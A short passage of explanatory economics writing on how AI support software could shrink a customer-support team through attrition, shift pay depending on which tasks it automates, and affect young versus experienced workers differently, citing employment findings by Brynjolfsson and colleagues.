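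How the company goes from 20 agents to 13 matters as much as the size of the cut. If five people leave in an ordinary year, the company can reach 13 in about 17 months by not replacing them. Agents who want to stay keep their jobs, but applicants find no vacancies. The American payroll records show this pattern, so an agent of 45 and a school leaver should draw different conclusions from the same table. The company also saves the two hours of training, but once its experienced agents retire, it will have nobody who has learned to trace a fault.

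Pay depends on which tasks the software takes over. In this example it takes the easy ones, so the remaining work needs more skill and might pay more. A tool that diagnosed faults and left people to read out the instructions could save as many hours, but far more people could do the remaining work, so wages might fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found changes mainly in employment, not in base pay. They also found that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, and fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on what textbooks and written procedures can teach. This gives the support agent a reason to ask for more of the difficult faults now, and to fill in the table again when the company changes models.
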